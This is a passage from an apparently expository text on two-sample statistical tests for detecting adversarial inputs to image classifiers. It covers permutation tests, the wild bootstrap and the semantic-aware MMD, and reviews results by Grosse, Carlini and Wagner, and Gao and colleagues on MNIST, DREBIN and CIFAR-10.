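| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | −0.64 |

The observed value is the largest of three equally likely values, so p = 1/3. Two points against two can never give a p-value below 1/3, however far apart the two sets are, so this test can't reject at 0.05. Four against four is the smallest equal split that can, with 35 distinct splits and a minimum p-value of 0.029. A large reference set removes this limit, since there are 5,151 ways to divide 100 reference inputs and two queries into groups of 100 and two. A small batch can therefore reach a small p-value, but in practice it seldom has the power to do so.

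### Inputs that depend on one another

The proof relied on the clean inputs being independent. Suppose the shopkeeper weighs 100 loaves baked in 25 trays, and the four loaves in each tray always weigh the same. The average then varies as much as an average of 25 independent loaves, with a standard deviation of 4 g instead of 2 g. A shopkeeper who assumes all 100 loaves are independent complains when the average is at least 3.3 g short, so an honest baker faces a complaint on about 21% of days instead of 5%.

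A permutation test has the same problem, because reshuffling separates near-identical images. Consider a query batch that contains 25 clean images in four nearly identical versions each. Of its 4,950 pairs, 150 have a similarity close to 1, which raises the average similarity within the batch. Reshuffling with a large reference set moves most of these versions into the reference set, leaving few near-duplicates together in the query batch. T₀ is then unusually high compared with the reshuffled values, even though nobody has altered the images.

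Dependence between draws can raise the permutation test's false-alarm rate far above α. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, measured this at α = 0.05 on pairs of samples with the same distribution. The false-alarm rate was 4% when both samples were independent draws. It rose to 53% when one sample came from a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm in which each draw depends on the one before, and to 68% when both did. On synthetic sounds whose waveform drifts slowly from one period to the next, it was between 96.5% and 99.5%.

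Gao and colleagues argue that adversarial inputs have this problem too. They built two adversarial datasets from CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets from 6/255 to 20/255:

- For one, they ran FGSM on the images that had trained the classifier. Each altered image therefore depends on a network that all the other images helped to shape.
- For the other, they attacked every test image four times with the Square attack, which uses the network's class scores instead of its gradients.

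They then drew two separate random subsets of 500 images from a dataset and computed the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of dependence between paired quantities. The mean score over 100 repetitions was 2.19 for clean images. It rose with the budget from 2.22 to 2.48 in the FGSM dataset and from 2.21 to 2.50 in the Square dataset.

These scores are weak evidence of dependence. The subsets are random, so two versions of the same photograph almost never form a pair, and HSIC can hardly detect their relationship. The estimator also includes each image's similarity to itself, which makes the score positive even for independent images, and higher when the images differ more. Added noise increases these differences in proportion to ε². In the FGSM dataset, the increase over the clean score is about 11 times larger at 20/255 than at 6/255, which matches the ratio of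 the squared budgets. The scores therefore probably reflect the size of the perturbation more than any dependence.

Gao and colleagues also report false-alarm rates within each dataset. An MMD test with a tuned Gaussian kernel exceeded its 5% limit on both adversarial datasets, but not on clean images. This is puzzling if the two samples were random subsets of one dataset, as they were for the HSIC scores. Every split of the chosen images is then equally likely, however closely the images are related, so a correctly run permutation test stays within its limit. Dependence causes false alarms when related inputs end up in the same sample, as they would if one person sent all four versions of an image in one batch. The excess false alarms must come from how the samples were formed or from some other part of the procedure.

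### The wild bootstrap

Their remedy was the wild bootstrap, which Chwialkowski and colleagues had adapted to kernel tests. It leaves every input in its place and gives it a random weight, or multiplier. The multipliers form a sequence in which each value resembles the one before:

$$W_t=\rho\,W_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\epsilon_t,\qquad \rho=e^{-1/l}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between neighbouring multipliers, and W₀ and all the ε_t are independent standard normal numbers (this ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget). Every multiplier has mean 0 and variance 1, and two multipliers *d* places apart have correlation e^(−d/l). The defender generates one sequence for the reference set and another for the queries, and subtracts from each sequence its own average. Calling the results W̃ and Ṽ, the defender computes

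$$B=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde W_i\tilde W_j\,k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde V_i\tilde V_j\,k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\tilde W_i\tilde V_j\,k(x_i,y_j)$$

If every multiplier were 1, *B* would be the biased estimate of the squared MMD. Repeating the calculation with new multipliers gives many values of *B*, and the alarm threshold is the value that a fraction α of them exceed.

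*B* simulates the variation due to chance alone. Each sample's average bump equals the mean embedding of its distribution plus a random error. The multipliers in a sequence sum to zero, so the mean embedding drops out of the weighted sum, leaving only the individual inputs' deviations. This happens whether or not P = Q, so with enough data an attack raises the observed MMD well above the threshold. Because neighbouring inputs get similar multipliers, their shared deviations add up, as they do in the real average. In the bakery, loaves from one tray would get nearly the same multiplier, so the simulated averages would vary by about 4 g, as the real averages do.

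The length parameter *l* sets how far the similarity between multipliers extends. Chwialkowski and colleagues used *l* = 20, which gives the multipliers of neighbouring inputs a correlation of 0.95 and those of inputs 20 places apart a correlation of 0.37. If *l* is too small, the multipliers don't capture the dependence between inputs. If it is too large, all the multipliers in a sequence are nearly equal, and subtracting their average leaves almost nothing, so the threshold is too low. The theory requires *l* to grow with the sample size, but more slowly.

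The method greatly reduced false alarms in their experiments but did not fully control them. On the sounds, the false-alarm rate was 14.5% with samples of 300 and 200, and 11.4% with samples of 900 and 600. The same increase in sample size raised the power to detect a real difference in the sounds from 60% to 99.5%. A version that doesn't subtract the average kept the false-alarm rate between 5% and 6% on the Gibbs samples. However, they applied it only to samples of equal size, and a defender usually has many more reference inputs than queries.

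The method still assumes that the inputs have an order in which dependence fades with distance, and that their statistical behaviour does not change along that order. An attacker who scatters four versions of an image across a batch violates the first assumption, because the versions remain dependent even when they are far apart. The reference set and the queries must also be independent of each other.

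The wild bootstrap's guarantee holds only for large samples, whereas the permutation test is valid at any size. On the four points, the wild bootstrap with independent multipliers gives a p-value of about 0.006, compared with 1/3 from the permutation test. Four clean inputs with these values would fall into this split a third of the time, so the bootstrap p-value is far too small.

Gao and colleagues tried eight values of *l* between 0.1 and 20 and chose 0.2 because it gave the false-alarm rate on clean images closest to 5%. At this value, neighbouring multipliers have a correlation of e⁻⁵, or less than 0.01, so they are practically independent.

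For independent data, *A kernel log-rank test of independence for right-censored data* (2019) quotes a theorem that even random plus and minus signs reproduce the right null distribution in large samples. *A general framework for the analysis of kernel-based tests* (2022) describes a two-sample wild bootstrap that requires only independent multipliers with mean 0 and variance 1. With *l* = 0.2, the method therefore suits independent inputs and can't correct for dependence between neighbours. Tuning *l* on independent clean images gives no reason to choose a larger value.

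### When dependence causes a false alarm

Gao and colleagues' claim that dependence made earlier detectors invalid seems too strong. Their problem definition assumes that clean queries are independent draws from P, and the permutation test is valid for such queries. If a batch contains four adversarial versions of one photograph, the null hypothesis is false and an alarm is correct, even if the near-duplicates set it off. The rates they measured within adversarial datasets come from comparing adversarial images with other adversarial images, which a defender with a clean reference set never does.

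Dependence among adversarial inputs affects how to interpret a detector's power. A test may detect a batch because it contains four versions of each image, but miss an attacker who alters each image only once. Evaluators should therefore measure power on batches with one version per image, or report the two cases separately.

The main risk of false alarms comes from clean queries that aren't independent, such as consecutive video frames or a seller's twenty marketplace photos of the same sofa. Zhou and colleagues' proof assumes independent queries, so its guarantee doesn't cover such batches. A permutation test may consistently flag them, as it did the sounds.

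A defender can reduce the problem by filling each batch with inputs from many unrelated users. A defender who knows which inputs belong together can instead reshuffle whole groups, provided that the reference set consists of similar groups of the same size. The proof then applies to groups instead of single inputs. Either way, the defender has fewer independent observations than inputs. With the correct threshold, a shopkeeper who weighs 100 loaves from 25 trays has only the power of a test on 25 independent loaves. If the baker makes every loaf 10 g light, the shopkeeper has an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with over 99% for 100 independent loaves.

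## Comparing raw inputs: the first results and their failure

In February 2017, Grosse and colleagues applied the MMD test to adversarial inputs. They compared the raw inputs, such as pixel values, so the test needed no access to the classifier. With 10 to 100 inputs, it detected most of the attacks they tried. Three months later, Carlini and Wagner reported that the same test missed a stronger attack even with 10,000 images. Grosse and colleagues conceded in a footnote to a later version of their paper that optimisation-based attacks defeat their approach, although such attacks require more computation.

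### The argument for a difference

Grosse and colleagues based their claim that adversarial and clean inputs must differ on three distributions for each class, such as the digit 5:

- The real distribution covers all the 5s that people write.
- The learned distribution is the classifier's approximation of the real one, which it forms from a limited number of training examples.
- The adversarial distribution covers altered 5s that the classifier gets wrong.

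An altered 5 is still a 5, so the researchers regard the adversarial distribution as compatible with the real one. But the adversarial distribution can't equal the one the classifier learned, or the classifier would label adversarial inputs correctly. They therefore expect a consistent two-sample test to detect a difference.

This doesn't quite follow. The defender's reference set contains clean inputs from the real distribution. Nobody can draw a reference set from the learned distribution, and many classifiers model only the boundaries between classes, not how inputs are distributed. The argument therefore shows that adversarial inputs differ from the learned distribution, which the test doesn't use.

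It also assumes that a classifier is right about any input that follows the distribution the classifier has learned, but classifiers make mistakes on clean inputs too. The neural network in the paper classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with flat boundaries, classified 92.7% correctly. A decision tree, which tests single pixels in sequence, classified only 67.4% correctly, so it got about a third of the clean digits wrong.

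Counting the classifier's errors fixes this part of the argument, as it did for the CIFAR-10 network, but a defender can't count them without the correct labels. The difference between adversarial and clean inputs may be hard to find in the pixels.

Grosse and colleagues hypothesised that a bounded number of inputs is enough to reveal the difference between adversarial and legitimate inputs, though they accept that guaranteed detection may require infinitely many. For any one attack the hypothesis is almost bound to be true, because a consistent test reaches any desired power at some finite batch size. Consistency doesn't help a defender much, however, because the defender needs to know whether that size is fifty or fifty million.

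They also acknowledge that they could test only existing attacks. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, examined whether adversarial images must leave the data manifold, the small part of the space of possible images that contains realistic ones. They generated letters from 1,000 fonts by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them. Because they knew these rules, they could take an adversarial image and search for the nearest image that the rules could produce. For ordinary adversarial images, this was almost always the original letter, which means the attack had moved the image almost straight off the manifold.

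However, Stutz and colleagues also made adversarial images that stay on or close to the manifold. Instead of changing pixels, they adjusted the settings of a model that generates images of one class until the classifier misclassified the image. The results included an 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar. These images were much harder to find, and Stutz and colleagues regard the classifier's mistakes on them as ordinary generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on the kind of input the classifier is supposed to handle.

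An attacker who sends only such images still sends an unusual selection, so the distributions differ. But the images lack the noise patterns of ordinary attacks, so a test that relies on those patterns would have little to detect. Existing attacks commonly produce inputs that leave the manifold, but the definition of an adversarial input does not require this.

### What the first test detected

Grosse and colleagues used three datasets:

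- MNIST consists of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels.
- DREBIN describes 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. They reduced its 545,333 yes-or-no features to 955.
- MicroRNA contains 3,966 blood serum samples, 1,280 of them from people with breast cancer. They kept five measurements per sample.

The experiments used FGSM and JSMA, along with two attacks for simpler classifiers. The SVM attack moves an input straight towards the boundary between two classes. The decision-tree attack looks for a short path through the tree to a different class and changes the features on that path.

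For each attack, they compared equal numbers of adversarial and clean inputs using a Gaussian-kernel MMD and set the threshold at α = 0.05 with 10,000 rounds of resampling. They repeated each test 200 times on fresh random samples and counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 tests rejected the null hypothesis, which implies a power above 98.5% (with 95% confidence). On clean data, the test accepted the null hypothesis about 95% of the time, as expected at α = 0.05. The table gives the smallest batch at which each attack was confidently detected.

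| Data | FGSM | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision-tree attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | Not detected |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | Not run | 50 |

A defender with thousands of reference inputs might need even fewer queries. The noise in the MMD depends on 1/n + 1/m, where n and m are the two sample sizes, so comparing 25 inputs with a very large reference set gives about as much noise as comparing 50 with 50.

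Some of these detections are less impressive than they look. Grosse and colleagues point out that DREBIN's features can only be 0 or 1, but FGSM and the SVM attack produce values in between. A rule that rejects any other value would catch every such app individually, whereas the MMD test needed 50 apps to detect FGSM. In the MicroRNA data, JSMA made large alterations, changing an average of three of the five measurements.

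The DREBIN results for JSMA and the decision-tree attack are stronger evidence, because both attacks changed only about two features out of 955. The test probably succeeded because such attacks keep changing the same few influential features, which makes those features unusually common or rare across a batch. But Grosse and colleagues let the attacks change any feature, so some of the altered apps might not have worked as malware.

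On MNIST, the SVM attack was easier to detect than FGSM despite its slightly smaller perturbation budget (0.25 against 0.275), probably because the direction of its changes varies less between images. With a linear classifier, the direction depends only on the two classes involved, so all 3s that the attacker wants classified as 5s move the same way. With a neural network, the gradient varies from image to image, so the changes partly cancel when the test averages over a batch.

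The decision-tree attack on MNIST altered about one pixel per image, and the test couldn't detect it at any of the batch sizes tried. It is the paper's clearest example of an attack that can greatly raise the error rate while hardly changing the quantity the test measures.

### Harmless changes

Grosse and colleagues also measured how far different alterations moved the digits from the original data, using random samples of 1,000. For comparison, they mirrored, blurred and subsampled the images, which are changes but not attacks.

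| Change | MMD | Energy distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.105 | 130.9 |
| Decision-tree attack | 0.100 | 130.7 |
| JSMA | 0.140 | 137.6 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.9 |
| SVM attack, ε = 0.25 | 0.524 | 186.3 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 | 214.0 |
| Mirroring | 0.306 | 135.0 |
| Blurring | 1.021 | 128.5 |
| Subsampling | 2.159 | 102.7 |

Blurring and subsampling changed the MMD more than any of the attacks did. With the decision-tree attack, the MMD was slightly lower than for unaltered digits, which is consistent with the test's failure to detect that attack.

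The column labels may be the wrong way round. Grosse and colleagues write that blurring significantly raises only the energy distance, which contradicts the table as labelled here. Another version of the paper swaps the labels and so agrees with that statement. The size of the numbers also suggests an error. A Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1, so the squared MMD can't exceed 2, but the value for subsampling is 2.159. The larger numbers can't be a standard Gaussian MMD either, unless the calculation scaled them. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing alterations within a column than as exact distances.

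Whichever label is correct, one of the two measures responded more strongly to blurring and subsampling than to any attack, so a defender who relied on it might get a stronger signal from a dirty lens than from an attacker. In *Failing Loudly*, a study of tests for changes in incoming data, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observe that distributions shift constantly in practice, often benignly. They propose finding the inputs that look most typical of the new data, obtaining correct labels for them and checking the classifier's accuracy. This can separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, but it requires someone to label the inputs.

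### Testing one class at a time

Grosse and colleagues then tried to reduce the number of inputs needed by testing each class separately. They grouped adversarial inputs either by the class the classifier wrongly assigned or by their original class, and compared them with clean examples of that class. Each cell below lists the batch size for the assigned class first, then for the original class.

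| Data | FGSM | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision-tree attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, hardest class | 50 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 10 / 10 | 50 / not detected |
| DREBIN, malware | 10 / 10 | 50 / 50 | 10 / 10 | 50 / not detected |
| DREBIN, benign | 10 / 10 | 50 / 50 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 50 |
| MicroRNA, control | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | Not run | 10 / 50 |
| MicroRNA, cancer | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | Not run | 10 / 10 |

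The assigned class did at least as well as the original class in every case, although one of the paper's graphs shows the original class working better for FGSM on MNIST. The paper's text also describes some of the reductions in batch size differently from its table. The figures here are from the table.

Comparing altered inputs with clean inputs from the assigned class should work better than comparing them with clean inputs from the original class. Suppose an attacker alters 3s so that the classifier labels them as 5s. The altered 3s differ from clean 3s only by the perturbation, but they also differ from clean 5s in shape, which is a much larger difference. The defender has to use the assigned class anyway, because the defender doesn't know the original class of an incoming input.

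This version of the test needs the classifier's predictions, and its smaller batch sizes can be misleading, because 50 inputs per class means 500 adversarial digits if the attacker spreads them evenly over ten classes. It needs fewer inputs in total mainly when the attacker targets one class. Running ten tests at α = 0.05 also gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm on clean data if the tests are independent, so each test needs a stricter threshold.

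The choice of reference inputs matters too. If the decision tree labels a set of clean digits as 5s, many of them may be other digits, since the tree is wrong about a third of the time. Comparing this set with true 5s could raise a false alarm. A fair test would compare incoming inputs that the tree labels as 5s with clean inputs that it labels the same way.

Grosse and colleagues found that mixing clean inputs into a batch made the attacks harder to detect, especially in small batches. They introduced the test mainly to study adversarial inputs. To identify single adversarial inputs, they proposed adding an extra output class to the classifier.

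### Carlini and Wagner's reply

Carlini and Wagner repeated the MMD test with their own attack. The attack targeted chosen wrong classes but was zero-knowledge, meaning it made no attempt to evade the test. They first confirmed that the test accepted two random sets of clean images. It also accepted adversarial images, with p above 0.05 for a set of 100 images and, on CIFAR-10, even for a set of 10,000.

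They concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial inputs "without significant modification", since the MMD test was among the most powerful available. Their experiment covered only one kernel on raw pixels, so it did not rule out modified tests.

The test's exact power is uncertain because Carlini and Wagner don't report how often it rejected in repeated trials. A test with 50% power would fail the standard of 200 rejections out of 200 but would still detect half of all adversarial batches.

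The comparison with 10,000 images also used every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, and Carlini and Wagner don't say where the clean images came from. If they were the same photographs before alteration, the two sets were not independent. Any unusual feature of the clean set would also appear in the adversarial set, making the observed MMD unusually small compared with the reshuffled values. The test could miss the attack for that reason alone.

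Their main finding does not depend on this comparison. Gao and colleagues ran the Gaussian-kernel test on CIFAR-10 against six attacks, including FGSM and PGD, mostly with sets of 500 images. The test again failed to detect the attacks.

### Why the results differed

The attacks differed greatly in the size of their changes, which can be compared by their L2 norm, or length. If FGSM changes all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.275, the change has a length of 0.275 × √784 = 7.7. Changing 16 pixels from black to white gives a length of 4. The lengths below for FGSM, JSMA and the two simpler attacks are upper limits calculated this way, while those for the Carlini–Wagner attack are averages that Carlini and Wagner measured.

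| Attack | Data | Length of change | Result of the MMD test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | MNIST | Up to 7.7 | Detected with 50 images |
| SVM attack | MNIST | Up to 7.0 | Detected with 10 |
| JSMA | MNIST | Up to 4.0 | Detected with 100 |
| Carlini–Wagner | MNIST | 2.05 | Not detected with 100 |
| Decision-tree attack | MNIST | Up to 1.0 | Not detected |
| Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | Not detected with 10,000 |

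The two papers are compatible because the test detected large changes and missed small ones, and the Carlini–Wagner attack is designed to find small ones. Its average change on CIFAR-10 would be less than one of 255 brightness steps if spread evenly over all the colour values in an image.

Attack strength can't fully explain the test's failures, because Gao and colleagues found that it also missed FGSM on CIFAR-10. They used budgets from 6/255 to 20/255, all less than a third of the 0.275 that Grosse and colleagues used on MNIST. Digits on a plain background stay readable even with a large budget.

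The plain background also makes alterations easier to find. Pixels near the border of an MNIST image are almost always exactly zero, but attacks often give them small positive values. Carlini and Wagner found this when they examined a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel based on principal components, the main directions in which images vary. The last 74 components, concentrated on the border, contributed less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in clean digits, so larger values on them suggested an attack. The same detector found no difference between clean and adversarial images on CIFAR-10, where the borders contain ordinary parts of the photograph.

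This trace was present in digits made with the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the principal-component detector could use it. The MMD test missed the same attack when given 100 images. The adversarial digits clearly differed from clean ones, so the test failed on MNIST because of its statistic.

On CIFAR-10, a rough calculation shows why a Gaussian kernel on pixels was such a poor choice. If each of the 3,072 colour values has a standard deviation of 0.25, two unrelated photographs are about √(2 × 3,072 × 0.25²) = 19.6 apart. Suppose the bandwidth equals that distance, as the median heuristic would roughly give. An average change of 0.169 is then less than 1% of a bandwidth, and the squared MMD can be at most

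$$\left(\frac{0.169}{19.6}\right)^2\approx 0.00007$$

For two independent clean sets, the biased estimate averages (1/n + 1/m)(1 − κ), where κ, the average similarity, is about 0.6. With 100 images in each set, this average is 0.008, about a hundred times the largest effect the attack could have, so even modest variation around it would hide the attack. With 10,000 images in each set, the average falls to 0.00008, close to the attack's largest possible effect. The test might then detect the attack if all the perturbations pushed in the same direction, but attacks on different images aimed at different classes push in many directions.

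Carlini and Wagner found that every raw-pixel detector they examined failed against stronger attacks. But another detector, which randomly switched off some of the network's units and measured how much its answers varied, flagged 95% of their adversarial images on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't try to evade it. The adversarial images therefore differed detectably from normal ones, even though the pixel test had failed on that dataset with 10,000 images. Gao and colleagues later blamed the pixel test's failure partly on its kernel. Rabanser and colleagues, who included FGSM among the shifts they tested, got their best results by running two-sample tests on a trained classifier's outputs instead of on pixels.

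## Comparing inputs by a network's internal features

The pixel test missed attacks that other detectors could find, so Gao and colleagues built an MMD test that compares features instead of pixels. They called it the semantic-aware MMD, or SAMMD, because a classifier uses these features to tell classes apart. They also tuned the kernel to increase the test's power and replaced the permutation test with the wild bootstrap. SAMMD detected the attacks on CIFAR-10 that the pixel test had missed.

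### Pixels and features

A Gaussian kernel on pixels is barely sensitive to the tiny changes made by the Carlini–Wagner attack, and little more sensitive to larger ones. Suppose an attacker changes every colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255, in a pattern unrelated to how the photograph differs from others. If the kernel's bandwidth is set to the typical distance between photographs, the altered photograph's similarity to an unrelated photograph falls only from 0.607 to 0.604.

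The altered images also become slightly less similar to one another, and the two effects nearly cancel in the squared MMD, leaving about 0.00001. For comparison, the biased estimate for two clean sets of 500 images averages 0.0016. Real perturbations share some patterns, so the true value may be larger, but the test still needs very many images to detect the difference.

Gao and colleagues found that tuning the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel made it perform much better. But the tuned kernel still uses a single bandwidth for every kind of image. Liu, Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) with two distributions, each made up of nine clusters of points. The clusters have the same centres in both distributions, but their shapes differ in a different way at each centre. A Gaussian kernel treats all directions alike at every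 centre, so it needs many samples to tell the distributions apart.

Features suit this problem better because an attack has to change them. The last step of most classifiers is linear: the score for class *c* is w_c·φ(x) + b_c, where φ(x) is the list of features in the layer before the output. To get a truck classified as an aeroplane, an attacker must raise the aeroplane score above the truck score. If the truck score starts out ahead by a margin *g*, the features must move by at least

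$$\frac{g}{\lVert w_{\text{aeroplane}}-w_{\text{truck}}\rVert}$$

however small the change in the pixels.

This argument is about single images, but the test compares distributions. Suppose an attack made the classifier label trucks as aeroplanes and equally many aeroplanes as trucks, and gave each image exactly the features of a typical member of its new class. The distribution of features would stay the same, and the test would have no power. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary attacks come close to this.

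Gao and colleagues found that the internal features of adversarial images differ from those of clean images in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, two image classifiers of the same design with 18 and 34 layers. In two-dimensional plots of the features, clean images formed a separate cluster for each class, and adversarial images lost this structure. Such plots distort distances, so the MMD between clean and adversarial images is better evidence. Gao and colleagues measured it at five layers of ResNet-18. It was larger in the late layers than in the early ones, so they chose the layer before the output for their detector. Adversarial images therefore influenced the detector's design, although the defender is supposed to have no knowledge of the attack.

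### The SAMMD kernel

Gao and colleagues took the form of their kernel from Liu and colleagues:

$$k(x,y)=\big[(1-\varepsilon_0)\,\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(y))+\varepsilon_0\big]\;q(x,y)$$

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel on the features, with bandwidth σ_φ, and *q* is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, with bandwidth σ_q. The number ε₀ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the perturbation budget.

- The feature kernel κ does most of the work. It gives a high score to two images that the classifier represents alike, even if their pixels differ.
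- The pixel kernel *q* multiplies everything else, so two images that are very far apart in pixels always get a low score. Liu and colleagues describe it as a safeguard against a network that maps very different inputs to similar features.
- The constant ε₀ stops the bracket from reaching zero, so pixels still count when the features have nothing in common.

For example, if ε₀ = 0.1 and two clean images have feature similarity 0.8 and pixel similarity 0.6, the kernel value is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1) × 0.6 = 0.49. If an attack on one of them lowers the feature similarity to 0.1 and leaves the pixel similarity at 0.6, the value falls to 0.11. A pixel kernel alone would give 0.6 in both cases.

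The kernel is also characteristic, because the squared MMD is linear in the kernel:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_k=(1-\varepsilon_0)\,\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\kappa q}+\varepsilon_0\,\mathrm{MMD}^2_q$$

Neither part can be negative, and the part from *q* is positive whenever P ≠ Q, since a Gaussian kernel on pixels is characteristic. The guarantee therefore comes entirely from the pixel kernel, which is far too weak to detect an attack in practice. If an attacker left the distribution of features unchanged, the test would still be consistent but might need a very large batch.

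In the kernels of Liu and colleagues, φ is a new network that the tester trains to separate the two samples, which can require fitting hundreds of thousands of parameters. Gao and colleagues use the classifier itself, unchanged, as φ, so the tester tunes only three parameters: ε₀, σ_φ and σ_q.

### What the tuning maximises

The best values for these parameters are the ones that give the test the most power. Suppose both sets contain *n* inputs, and for positions *i* and *j* let

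$$H_{ij}=\big[k(x_i,x_j)-k(x_i,y_j)\big]+\big[k(y_i,y_j)-k(y_i,x_j)\big]$$

The average of H_ij over all i ≠ j is an unbiased estimate of the squared MMD. If P ≠ Q, a central limit theorem applies: for large *n* the estimate is roughly normal, with mean MMD² and standard deviation σ/√n, where

$$\sigma^2=4\big(\mathbb{E}[H_{12}H_{13}]-\mathbb{E}[H_{12}]^2\big)$$

For clean batches, the estimate varies on the smaller scale of 1/n. The alarm threshold is therefore r/n, where *r* settles to a constant as *n* grows. Power is the probability that the estimate exceeds this threshold:

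$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2-r/n}{\sigma/\sqrt n}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma}-\frac{r}{\sqrt n\,\sigma}\right)$$

The signal, √n MMD²/σ, grows with *n*, while the threshold's contribution, r/(√n σ), shrinks. For large samples the signal decides the power, so the best kernel is approximately the one that maximises

$$J=\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma}$$

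The defender estimates both quantities from samples, then improves the three parameters by gradient ascent. Adding a tiny constant to the variance estimate keeps the ratio from becoming extremely large when σ is close to zero.

Maximising the MMD alone is a poor way to train the kernel. Multiplying a kernel by 100 also multiplies the squared MMD by 100, but the threshold grows by the same factor, so the test results stay the same. The ratio *J* doesn't change, because σ grows too. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the training objective by comparing 400 real handwritten digits with 400 from a generative network. Their deep kernel had 99.6% power when they trained it to maximise *J*, 76.0% when they trained it to maximise the MMD, and 80.3% when they trained it as an ordinary classifier between the two sets.

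For small batches, the kernel with the higher *J* can be the wrong choice because *J* leaves out the threshold. The table applies the power formula to two invented kernels, both with σ = 0.1. Kernel A has MMD² = 0.01 and *r* = 1, so *J* = 0.1. Kernel B has MMD² = 0.008 and *r* = 0.5, so *J* = 0.08.

| Inputs in each set | Power of A | Power of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 24% | 44% |
| 200 | 76% | 78% |
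| 500 | 96% | 94% |

The tuning would choose A, the better kernel at 500 inputs but much the worse one at 50. (The normal approximation is also least reliable for small sets.)

Gao and colleagues extend the formula to dependent adversarial inputs, for which σ gains an extra factor C₁. They leave C₁ out of the tuning because it has an upper bound. However, C₁ can differ between kernels, so the kernel with the largest *J* doesn't necessarily give the most powerful test for such inputs.

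### The price of splitting the batch

Tuning the kernel on the same inputs used for the test causes too many false alarms, unless the defender retunes it for every reshuffle. Retuning can mean training hundreds of kernels for one test, so Liu et al. and Gao et al. instead tune the kernel on one part of each set and run the test on the rest.

A defender usually has plenty of reference inputs, so the main constraint is how many suspect queries the test needs. In the main SAMMD experiments, Gao and colleagues tuned the kernel on 500 clean and 500 adversarial images and then tested other sets of 500, so a result for "500 images" required 1,000 suspect ones. They also tested sets as small as 10, which would have required 510 suspect images if the tuning sets stayed at 500.

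If a defender has a fixed batch of queries, using some to tune the kernel may improve it but leaves fewer for the test. Kernel A has 76% power with 200 queries and 50% with 100. If the defender uses half of 200 queries for tuning, the tuned kernel needs a *J* about 71% higher than A's to reach 76% power with the other half, assuming r/σ stays the same.

The defender also cannot save queries by tuning on very few of them. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that with too few training samples the estimate of *J* is poor and the kernel overfits. SAMMD should be less affected than a kernel with hundreds of thousands of parameters. Liu and colleagues also derive that, for the best split, the tuning part should grow in proportion to (N√log N)^(3/4), where *N* is the total number of inputs. Ignoring the logarithm, a defender with 16 times as much data should use about half as large a share of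 it for tuning. The result doesn't give an actual percentage because the constant is unspecified.

The classifier two-sample test splits its data for the same reason, and Liu and colleagues show that it is itself an MMD test. If the classifier *f* labels an input "reference" when f(x) > 0, the corresponding kernel equals ¼ when both inputs get that label and 0 otherwise. The MMD with this kernel equals the distance between the classifier's accuracy and ½. The classifier test fixes its whole decision rule on the training half, whereas a deep-kernel test fixes only how to represent the inputs and uses the test half to determine which function of that representation separates the sets best. Liu and colleagues credit part of their kernels' advantage to this more efficient use of the data.

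### The SAMMD experiments

Gao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They attacked both networks with FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, AutoAttack, the Square attack and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. The iterative attacks took up to 20 steps. In the main comparison, they limited perturbations to 8/255 under L∞ and tested sets of 500 images at α = 0.05. For each tuned kernel they ran 100 tests on fresh subsets, and they repeated the whole process 20 times.

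The table lists the tests they compared, with the average running time on PGD images from CIFAR-10.

| Test | What it compares | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMD-G | Pixels, with a fixed Gaussian kernel | 1.2 |
| SCF | Pixels, at a few tuned frequencies | 3.6 |
| MMD-O | Pixels, with a tuned Gaussian kernel | 11.1 |
| SAMMD | The classifier's features and pixels | 12.5 |
| MMD-D | Newly learned features and pixels | 47.3 |
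| ME | Pixels, through similarities to a few tuned points | 56.3 |
| C2ST, two versions | The output of a newly trained classifier | 48.8 and 160.8 |

SAMMD had the highest power against all six attacks. It also had the highest power at every budget from 6/255 to 20/255 and on batches that mixed adversarial with clean images. All the tests detected attacks more easily on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. SAMMD was also the most powerful on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, where Gao and colleagues used a Wide ResNet and tried PGD and AutoAttack. SAMMD's false-alarm rate on clean images was 5.3% on SVHN and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet.

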